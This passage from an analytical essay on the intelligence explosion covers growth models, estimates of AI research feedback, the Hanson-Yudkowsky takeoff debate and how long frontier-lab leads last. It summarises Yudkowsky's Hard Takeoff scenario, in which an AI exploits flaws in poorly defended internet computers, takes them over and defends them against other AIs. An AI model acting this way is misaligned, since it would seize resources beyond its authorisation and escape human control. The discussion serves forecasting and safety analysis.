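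The last objection is computational complexity. For some problems, the work needed by every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so even a computer a thousand times faster can handle only slightly larger cases. McDermott made a related point using the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have no fast general solution method even though checking an answer is fast. Muehlhauser and Salamon accepted the conjecture but denied that it counts against an intelligence explosion. People face the same limits and still do science, mostly by settling for approximate answers or solving an easier problem instead. An AI could do the same, and would only need to do it better than people.

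### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a different objection in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017). He argued that intelligence exists only in a particular body and environment. A human brain raised without other people would not become much of a human mind, and most of what a clever person can do comes from language, books and tools that others made. On this view, improving a brain alone soon stops helping, because its surroundings limit what it can do. He added that people with extremely high IQs mostly lead ordinary lives.

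Intelligence does depend on culture, but an AI can use the culture that already exists. Chalmers had answered earlier critics similarly, saying that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, designers can provide them. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't grow up to do science, so the brain makes an enormous difference even in the same surroundings. The point about high IQs is weaker still, because the range of human intelligence is narrow compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees.

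Chollet's objection is stronger as an argument about speed. If civilisation holds most of our intelligence, going far beyond it requires building new instruments, collecting new data and getting many minds to work together, all of which take longer than editing a program. He also argued that science is already a self-improving system, since it makes the tools that scientists use, and that its progress has been roughly linear despite exponentially growing resources.

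### Thorstad's burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad combined several of these points in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argued that the hypothesis rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions", and that Chalmers and Bostrom had not done enough to defend them. He thought the claim that growth will accelerate over several orders of magnitude was extraordinary and so needed very good evidence. Experience, he argued, suggests instead that ideas get harder to find, that single slow steps hold up whole processes, and that resources run out.

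He also pointed to fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where computing power grew exponentially but performance rose only linearly. In chess, that result depends on how performance is measured. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Better software also contributed to the progress. Yudkowsky compared IBM's Deep Blue with a later program that ran on about a fifth of the computing power and was rated 500 points higher, enough to expect 95% of the points in a match.

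Weather forecasting is a better example for Thorstad's argument. Useful forecasts have reached about one day further ahead per decade, which is unimpressive on any scale. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere multiply, so each extra day requires far more accurate measurements. Some valuable abilities will probably be this hard to improve at any level of intelligence.

Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom made a runaway look possible without showing that it is likely. But the claim that ideas get harder to find is quantitative, and economists have measured it.

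### Harder ideas, more researchers

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity fell nearly everywhere they looked, including crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole. For the whole economy it has halved about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

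Moore's law is their best-known case. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by almost 7% a year.

The 18-fold rise is strong evidence against the view that new ideas always take the same effort to find, but it supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Chips doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. Yudkowsky's paper credits Carl Shulman with illustrating this gap by noting that Intel does not employ 343 million people. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would have supplied up to 100% more research effort.

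Estimates for the economy as a whole are much less favourable. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each time productivity doubles, the research effort needed for the next doubling rises more than eightfold. To keep pace, research ability would also have to rise more than eightfold, and better technology has never given human researchers a gain close to that.

AI systems that do research could still produce a burst of progress. Suppose their arrival multiplied research effort by a thousand, and effort then stayed at that level. If difficulty kept rising as Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy, the first year would bring about 75 years' worth of progress at the ordinary rate. The second would bring only 13, and a full century's worth would take just under four years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that AI could drive a century of technological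 progress in a few years. Such a burst would transform the world, but it would not be a runaway process, because progress slows as soon as research effort stops growing.

The calculation assumes that a thousand times the effort would get a thousand times as much done. It probably wouldn't, since researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments. However, Bloom and colleagues' data cover only human researchers, whose numbers have grown but whose brains have not improved. Yudkowsky expected extra copies to help less than faster minds, and faster minds less than better ones, but nobody has data on faster or better minds.

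### The quantity in dispute

Suppose that reaching a level of intelligence N takes a total research effort proportional to N^a, and that minds at that level supply effort each year in proportion to N^b. The number a measures how fast improvements get harder. The number b measures how fast research ability grows, whether through more minds, faster minds or better ones. To get from one level to the next, the minds have to supply the extra effort required, which gives

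dN/dt ∝ N^(1 + b − a)

This is the growth equation with p = 1 + b − a. If b is larger than a, research ability rises faster than difficulty, and the growth rate rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If a is larger, the growth rate falls, though the total may still grow a great deal.

In these terms, Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that a does not exceed b. Naam assumed that a is 2. Transistor counts give an a of about 0.2 and the whole American economy gives about 3, so there is past evidence for both sides, but neither figure comes from measuring intelligence. For AI software, researchers usually assume that b is 1 and estimate 1/a, which they call r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If b is 1, a runaway requires r to be greater than 1.

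## How strongly does AI speed up AI research?

Suppose AIs do all the research at a laboratory with a fixed number of computers. If software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, and the laboratory does twice as much research each year. Whether progress then speeds up depends on r.

Because efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of total research effort, it is proportional to total effort raised to the power r. To double efficiency, the AIs have to multiply total effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before it. But twice as many researchers are now working on it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

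2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2 this factor is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last and progress slows down. In the growth equation, p = 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

The table shows how much depends on r if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
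|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 years |

### How large is r?

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether automated research would cause an explosion in software alone. The same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, the lowest and highest values in the table. The width of the range, from 9,000 years to 15 months, suggests that nobody knows the answer.

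Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, outline where the estimate came from. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had compared research inputs with gains in computing efficiency in several areas of AI, and found that each doubling of inputs went with 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden then allowed for kinds of progress other than efficiency and made further adjustments.

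The underlying data are poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) presented estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The estimates fell on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it. Ho and Whitfill warned that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

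A cruder method gives a similar answer. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both triple every year, which gives an r of 1. But one of the estimates it reviews has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1.

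All this assumes that a better algorithm helps as much on a small computer as on a large one. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that it doesn't. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new algorithms help mainly on bigger machines, the gains will shrink once the stock of computers stops growing, which is the situation in the r model. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected bigger machines, in which case they could look for other kinds if bigger machines stopped coming.

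### Three feedback loops

AIs could also improve the hardware they run on. Davidson and colleagues distinguished three feedback loops and gave rough odds that each would produce accelerating progress by itself once AI had fully automated the work.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model | About three months to train a new leading model | about 50% | 10¹³-fold |
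| Chip technology | Do the research and design work of chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and make a large stock of chips | about 65% | a further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Direct robots that mine materials and build and run chip factories | Years to build a factory | about 80% | a further 10⁵-fold on Earth |

They expected the software loop to start first, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data from their own work. The chip engineering loop would come next, since chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and run their experiments in the physical world. The factory loop would start last, because building factories without people would require advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

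The loops could drive three kinds of explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop. If that loop is too weak, software and chip technology together could drive what Davidson and colleagues called an AI-technology explosion. A full-stack explosion uses all three loops. They thought the two-loop combination was about 75% likely to accelerate and the full stack about 90% likely.

The odds of acceleration rise with each feedback loop. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Thinking alone would achieve less, since that figure counts every input, but it could fall a good deal and still exceed the one doubling needed for acceleration. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so any improvement in their design favours acceleration unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

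These percentages are judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Even if they are accurate, they give only limited support to a hard takeoff, because the feedback loop most likely to accelerate takes years to complete each cycle. A takeoff within months would depend almost entirely on software, where the odds of acceleration are about even.

Even with r below 1, full automation could bring a period of rapid progress before the pace slowed. The 10¹³-fold room for improvement in software would allow about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if capabilities kept increasing with computing power as they have in recent years.

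### Do experiments hold the software loop back?

The calculation with r assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. But researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more computers than before, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much a shortage of computing would slow AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. Economists estimate this elasticity by measuring how much firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example through better choices about which ones to run. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits overall progress.

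Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They showed that if the elasticity is below 1, extra AI labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. A software explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find so quickly that even a human team of fixed size would cause one, which they considered fairly implausible.

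Two ways of measuring the input gave opposite answers. Using computing power itself gave an elasticity of 2.58, well into the range for substitutes. Counting experiments close to the size of the largest models gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the paper's economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

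The two models use the same history but measure prices differently. One uses the price of computing, which fell steeply relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, while companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. Firms that spend a larger share on an input as it gets cheaper are treating it as a substitute for other inputs. The other model uses the price of one experiment near the size of the largest AI models, which rose faster than wages because those AI models grew so fast. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

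Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the model that depends on that number. The ratio is also in doubt for OpenAI, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that experiments took 90% of the company's research and training computing in 2024. A wrong ratio would bias the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over time.

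The substitutes result is also less firm than it looks. Whitfill and Wu described the results of several checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating the price of computing differently lowered the elasticity in that model from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1.

How much researchers can learn from small experiments matters more than either estimate. If a trial at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, a laboratory can run a thousand trials with the resources of one full-size trial. AIs that predicted such results better than people would ease the bottleneck, but nobody has shown how much better they could be.

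### The tasks left to people

Until AI can do every part of the research, people are a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that a partly automated laboratory could achieve with unlimited computing:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, assumed to be below 1. If σ is close to 0, automating 90% of tasks raises capacity at most 10-fold, because people still have to do the remaining tenth. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100-fold. Automating 99% of tasks raises the limits to 100-fold for σ close to 0 and 10,000-fold for σ of 0.5.

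A laboratory could automate most of its work and see only a modest speedup, then accelerate sharply as the last few human tasks were automated. This makes it risky to extrapolate from the early speedup.

Anthropic says it has already met this kind of bottleneck. Its AI model Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic compared this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that when one part of a process is sped up, the slower parts limit the overall speed. The formula reduces to that law when σ is close to 0.

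### Has progress accelerated?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

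That looks like strong evidence of acceleration, but it became harder to interpret during 2026. In March METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time were about four months. By May the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that point. METR did not consider its June measurements robust either, so the time horizon can't show whether progress sped up again in mid-2026.

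Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth sped up once and has been steady since, which looks more like a jump to a faster rate than like runaway acceleration.

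Growth in ordinary inputs may be enough to explain this pace. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which a tenfold increase in either training computing or efficiency adds about 15 ECI points. If computing grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year, and it has risen slightly less. This check is rough because the estimate of computing growth since 2024 is uncertain, but it leaves no obvious extra progress to attribute to AI's help with research.

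Both measurements record how capable the models are, whatever the cause. Because companies have also been spending far more on computers and staff, faster progress is not in itself evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

### How much of the research does AI do?

The most striking figures come from the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic found its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a program can grow longer without getting better and most code contains no new idea.

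Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is more relevant than a count of lines of code, because a laboratory with too few computers needs good judgement about what to try. But it tests single decisions, and a research project involves a long series of them.

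Surveys give lower and less certain figures. Technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues thought the latter figure was very likely too high. People don't judge their own productivity reliably, and a 2025 METR study of experienced programmers found that AI tools slowed them down.

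In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic acknowledged that Claude models had themselves rated Claude's work. Despite this rise, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety and capability report from the same month, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

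The two findings are compatible. Suppose that AI did 26% of the tasks instantly and gave no help with the rest. By the formula above, research capacity would less than double, rising by at most 35% if σ is close to 0 and by about 83% if σ is 0.5. The real increase could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower because it does not do its own share instantly.

OpenAI's data also give sceptics some support. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That is good evidence that OpenAI finds the models useful, but weaker evidence about results, because the figure measures computing used rather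 than research produced, and a hundredfold rise from a tiny share can still be a small share.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combined such figures into a single test. They called acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computers. This happens when

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

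They took r to be 1. The last term is about 6.5, counting each multiplication of efficiency by e (about 2.7) as one unit of growth. Research effort therefore has to rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to it raised the company's research productivity by more than about 15%.

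The estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. It assumes no benefit from AI at the start and uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported for the end. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, would give 4%. To meet the condition across the whole period, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

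They concluded that the loops are probably not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, but are getting stronger. This is reasonable, but less certain than the gap between their 9% estimate of the gain and the 15% threshold suggests. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below their estimate. And if the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, the recent rate was already about 15%.

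The fourfold figure, on the other hand, probably overstates how much AI speeds up research. The staff may have overestimated it, and it describes only the work of people. Research also needs computing for experiments, and faster programmers don't create more of it. Some errors in these estimates make AI's effect look too large and others make it look too small, and nobody outside the companies has the data to say which are larger. Cunningham and colleagues asked the companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

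Even if AI research passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. AI may be best at improving parts of the process where a computer can check the result, such as the code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already runs at half the possible speed, perfecting it can only double the speed, and the parts that AI cannot improve then limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues called such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They also thought that AI progress might accelerate in mathematics, programming and AI benchmarks well before it did in messier work.

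The calibration leaves out a slower feedback loop through revenue and investment. More capable models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for more computers. Companies already benefit from this, so capabilities could accelerate even if the software loop alone never sustained itself. The laboratories would then depend on power stations, chip factories and willing investors. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

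In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it 8%. A paper by 22 researchers that appeared on 28 September 2026 looked at how soon AI might take over longer pieces of research. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. AI would then do many of the human tasks that now limit the loop, but it would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

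## Would one project pull ahead of everyone else?

If AI research begins to speed itself up, the gains could stay inside one laboratory or spread through the economy. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008 on a blog they shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

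Much of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about whether a takeoff would be local, with one project outgrowing everyone else, or distributed, with many projects growing together. Both expected very fast change. According to Haggstrom (2013), a Swedish mathematician who described the debate on his blog, Hanson expected cheap uploads to transform work and the economy quickly. Yudkowsky gave more weight to an intelligence explosion that would produce an AI able to take over the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours.

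### Yudkowsky's single system

Hanson summarised his opponent's argument before answering it:

1. A machine can rewrite all its own code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts.
2. The machine improves faster as it gets smarter, and faster still if it can usefully change more of its parts.
3. A system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, however far behind it starts.
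4. So if its advantage in growth rate is large enough, one computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

Yudkowsky put his thesis differently, but step 3 of the summary shows where the two men disagreed. Suppose an AI starts with a millionth of the capability of the rest of the world. To catch up, it needs about 20 more doublings than everyone else. It would get there in about three weeks if it gained one extra doubling a day, or in ten years if it gained one every six months. Step 3 also assumes that everyone else keeps growing at the old rate. If they can buy, copy or steal whatever makes the AI grow, they speed up too.

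In his December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky described how an AI might get far ahead before anyone could copy it. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already identified. It then finds flaws in the software of poorly defended computers on the internet and takes them over. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also apply to much more hardware. In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, he added that the AI might then defend those computers against other AIs.

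His main historical example was the human brain. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, by his figure, and their brains have much the same anatomy as ours, but only humans developed science and took over the planet. Four chimpanzee brains have about the volume of one human brain, but four chimpanzees together can't do what one person can. He thought this suggested a threshold in general intelligence, where a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. If AI has a similar threshold, the first project to cross it might get far ahead of the others.

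He said the evidence suggests this only "lightly", because the two lineages separated long enough ago for many small adaptations to add up. He was right to be cautious, since the comparison shows that a small difference in design can matter enormously, but not that one laboratory would find the crucial change well before its rivals.

### Hanson's leaky economy

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which picks a set of tools useful for improving one another and keeps its main improvements secret. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

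The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to create tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first computer mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

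On a larger scale, he pointed to farming and industry. Each led to much faster growth, but no single group kept the gains to itself. He contrasted them with the origin of life, when one form eliminated all trace of any others. He thought the main difference was that information had come to leak much more easily, partly because people shared more standards.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if the first to arrive can easily seize something valuable. It tends to be smaller if competitors can see what the leader is doing, use the same standards or need each other's products.

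Yudkowsky agreed with all of these factors and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to compete. He thought this feedback helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. They largely agreed on which factors matter but disagreed about how strong each would be for AI.

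One such factor was trade between AIs. Minds with different designs may store knowledge in incompatible ways, which would make it hard for one AI to use what another has learned. Hanson thought this gave developers a strong reason to make sharing easier, since AIs that could share would do better. He expected AI developers to trade parts, ideas and content much as companies in other industries do. Language models give this view some support, because they can all exchange text, and a developer can train one model on another's answers even if their internal designs differ.

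### How well do the historical cases fit AI?

Yudkowsky objected to the farming example because agriculture supported more human brains but didn't make each one better. Hunters could learn to farm because they had the same kind of brain as farmers, but a chimpanzee can't learn science by watching scientists. If an AI improves its own mind while its rivals' minds stay the same, the rivals are more like the chimpanzee than the hunters.

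Hanson's point about leaks suggests a reply. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human genes or buy human brains, but a rival laboratory can hire the leader's engineers and buy the same computers. Humans also won as a whole species, made up of many groups that competed and copied one another's inventions. The human case is therefore better evidence that one kind of mind can displace another than that one project can displace all the others.

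The industrial example is only partly reassuring. Britain industrialised first, but it couldn't stop its methods from spreading quickly between firms and to countries such as Germany and the United States, which both made more steel than Britain by 1900. Most countries outside Europe and North America took much longer to catch up, which gave the early industrialisers time to conquer many of them. By 1914 European empires ruled most of Africa and much of Asia.

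Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence than either of these, because his team was small and people using its tools still did nearly all the thinking. It does show that having the right idea early is not enough to pull ahead.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges Hanson's position, with its forecast about brain emulation, probably less relevant than in 2008, because machine learning has progressed much faster than emulation. It says Paul Christiano has taken over the gradualist side, although he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Hanson's argument about leaks, however, doesn't depend on emulation and applies equally well to trained neural networks.

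### Speed and concentration

In a June 2008 post, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would not be limited to the one-month economic doubling times Hanson had discussed. He added that it would not have to cooperate with large societies of its equals either, but called that "a separate topic".

Whether one project would pull ahead is a separate question from how fast the takeoff would be. An economy of uploads could double every month while thousands of companies owned the uploads and traded with one another. One company can also pull ahead slowly. The Dutch company ASML spent about two decades developing machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips, and it became the only commercial supplier.

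However, the speed of a takeoff does affect whether one project pulls ahead, because rivals need time to copy an advance. If copying takes four months, the leader gains little in a takeoff that lasts ten years. In a takeoff that lasts one month, rivals couldn't copy even the first advance until the takeoff was over. The lead therefore depends on how fast the leader improves compared with how fast its improvements spread.

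### How long do leads last now?

The best current evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as much fiercer competition, which is only partly right because Epoch counted models rather than companies. Three of OpenAI's models (o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) took the lead from other OpenAI models, so a company can shorten the median by itself if it releases models more often. OpenAI led on Epoch's scores for the whole year to June 2026, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

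Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, which gave Anthropic its first lead since 2024. When Epoch recalculated the scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. Each model's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide.

The size of the gaps is more informative. The table shows the best public models from six developers, based on Epoch's data to June 2026. The last column converts each gap into time, using the index's recent growth of about 14 points a year.

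| Developer | Best model | Score | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | one week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | five months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | six months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | seven months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | seven months |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. This figure treats an open model as caught up if the closed one is not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months. National differences are more persistent. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and according to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months,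 with a range of 4 to 14.

These gaps fit Hanson's account well. Researchers change employers and publish papers, and anyone can study a rival's model once it is on sale. But the race could also be close because several companies have been buying more chips and hiring more people at the same time. In that case, similar results would be weaker evidence of leaks, and a company that found a way to get much more research out of the same resources might pull ahead.

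Open models may also lag further behind closed ones than public results show. Epoch notes that leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, and that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

### What would full automation change?

All these measurements come from laboratories where people still direct the research. If AIs did all the research, a lead of the same length could give a much larger advantage. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, seven weeks apart. The leader's software efficiency would be about 1.2 times its rival's if efficiency doubled every six months, and 128 times if it doubled every week.

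If the percentage growth rate keeps rising, the ratio of the leader's output to its rival's also rises. In the growth equation with p = 2, output would become infinite at a definite date, and a laboratory seven weeks behind would get there seven weeks later. A year before the leader reaches that date, its output is only 13% higher than its rival's. Seven weeks before, it is twice as high, and one day before, it is 50 times as high. With steady exponential growth the ratio stays the same, and if the percentage growth rate falls, the ratio gradually shrinks.

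Real growth would stop before reaching infinity, and the calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. It is hard to predict how much the follower would learn. A laboratory with no human researchers could not lose any to competitors, and it might keep its best models for internal use. But anyone who stole the file containing a trained model's weights, and had enough computers to run it, would have a copy of the leader's entire research staff.

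Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that suddenly multiplies its hardware also looks less likely than it did in 2008. The AI in his example used a thousand processors, which left many more for it to take. A laboratory that already ran a tenth of the world's AI chips could increase its supply at most tenfold by taking all the rest. To grow further, it would need new chips, and unless it could build its own factories, it would have to buy them from companies that also sell to its rivals.

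## Can anything be predicted about what follows?

Forecasts about how fast a takeoff would be, or who would lead it, extend roughly to the point where superhuman minds appear. Vinge's word "singularity" refers to this limit. In his NASA paper, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Five years later, his critics asked him how literally he meant the wall.

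In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on the idea because most conversations about it wandered too much to test it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. A two-week debate on the Extropians' mailing list in September 1998 was open to anyone.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". A forecaster in 1900 would have got much of the twentieth century wrong, but someone could have explained its inventions to her because people with minds like hers made them. Advances after a singularity would be harder for people to understand because minds unlike theirs would be making them.

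Vinge called this the mild form of his claim and thought it very credible. He also intuitively favoured a strong form, in which people could not understand superhuman minds even in general terms, but admitted he had no decisive argument for it. Neither form means that nothing can be known. He enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and wrote that such speculation would be a matter of life and death in a soft takeoff.

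Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist and one of the thirteen, gave a useful definition of the extreme claim. An event is predictable to some degree if we have reason to give its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. In 1996, for example, Bill Clinton was not certain to beat Bob Dole, but he was much more likely to win than to lose. Mitchell Porter joked on the list that he had discovered what would happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. If nothing can be known, every outcome is equally likely and his method becomes a serious one, but its results still depend on how we divide the possibilities. If the only two are "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out", extinction gets a probability of a half, but if we split survival into three kinds, extinction gets a quarter.

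Hanson was also dissatisfied with the mild form, complaining on the list that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Earlier in the debate, Hanson had argued that the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people accept that our descendants a billion years from now might be very hard for us to imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that a change of that size could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. If it took centuries, people could revise their forecasts along the way.

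### Insects, goldfish and people

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans with goldfish trying to understand people. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the American programmer Hal Finney examined a similar comparison with insects. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so it is no surprise that they don't understand us. He thought the fair test was whether an insect's simple built-in model of the world works when it meets a person, and often it does. A butterfly flees large animals, which is the right response to someone with a net, and lice and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years. He concluded that we might similarly predict the aspects of posthuman behaviour that our own concepts can express.

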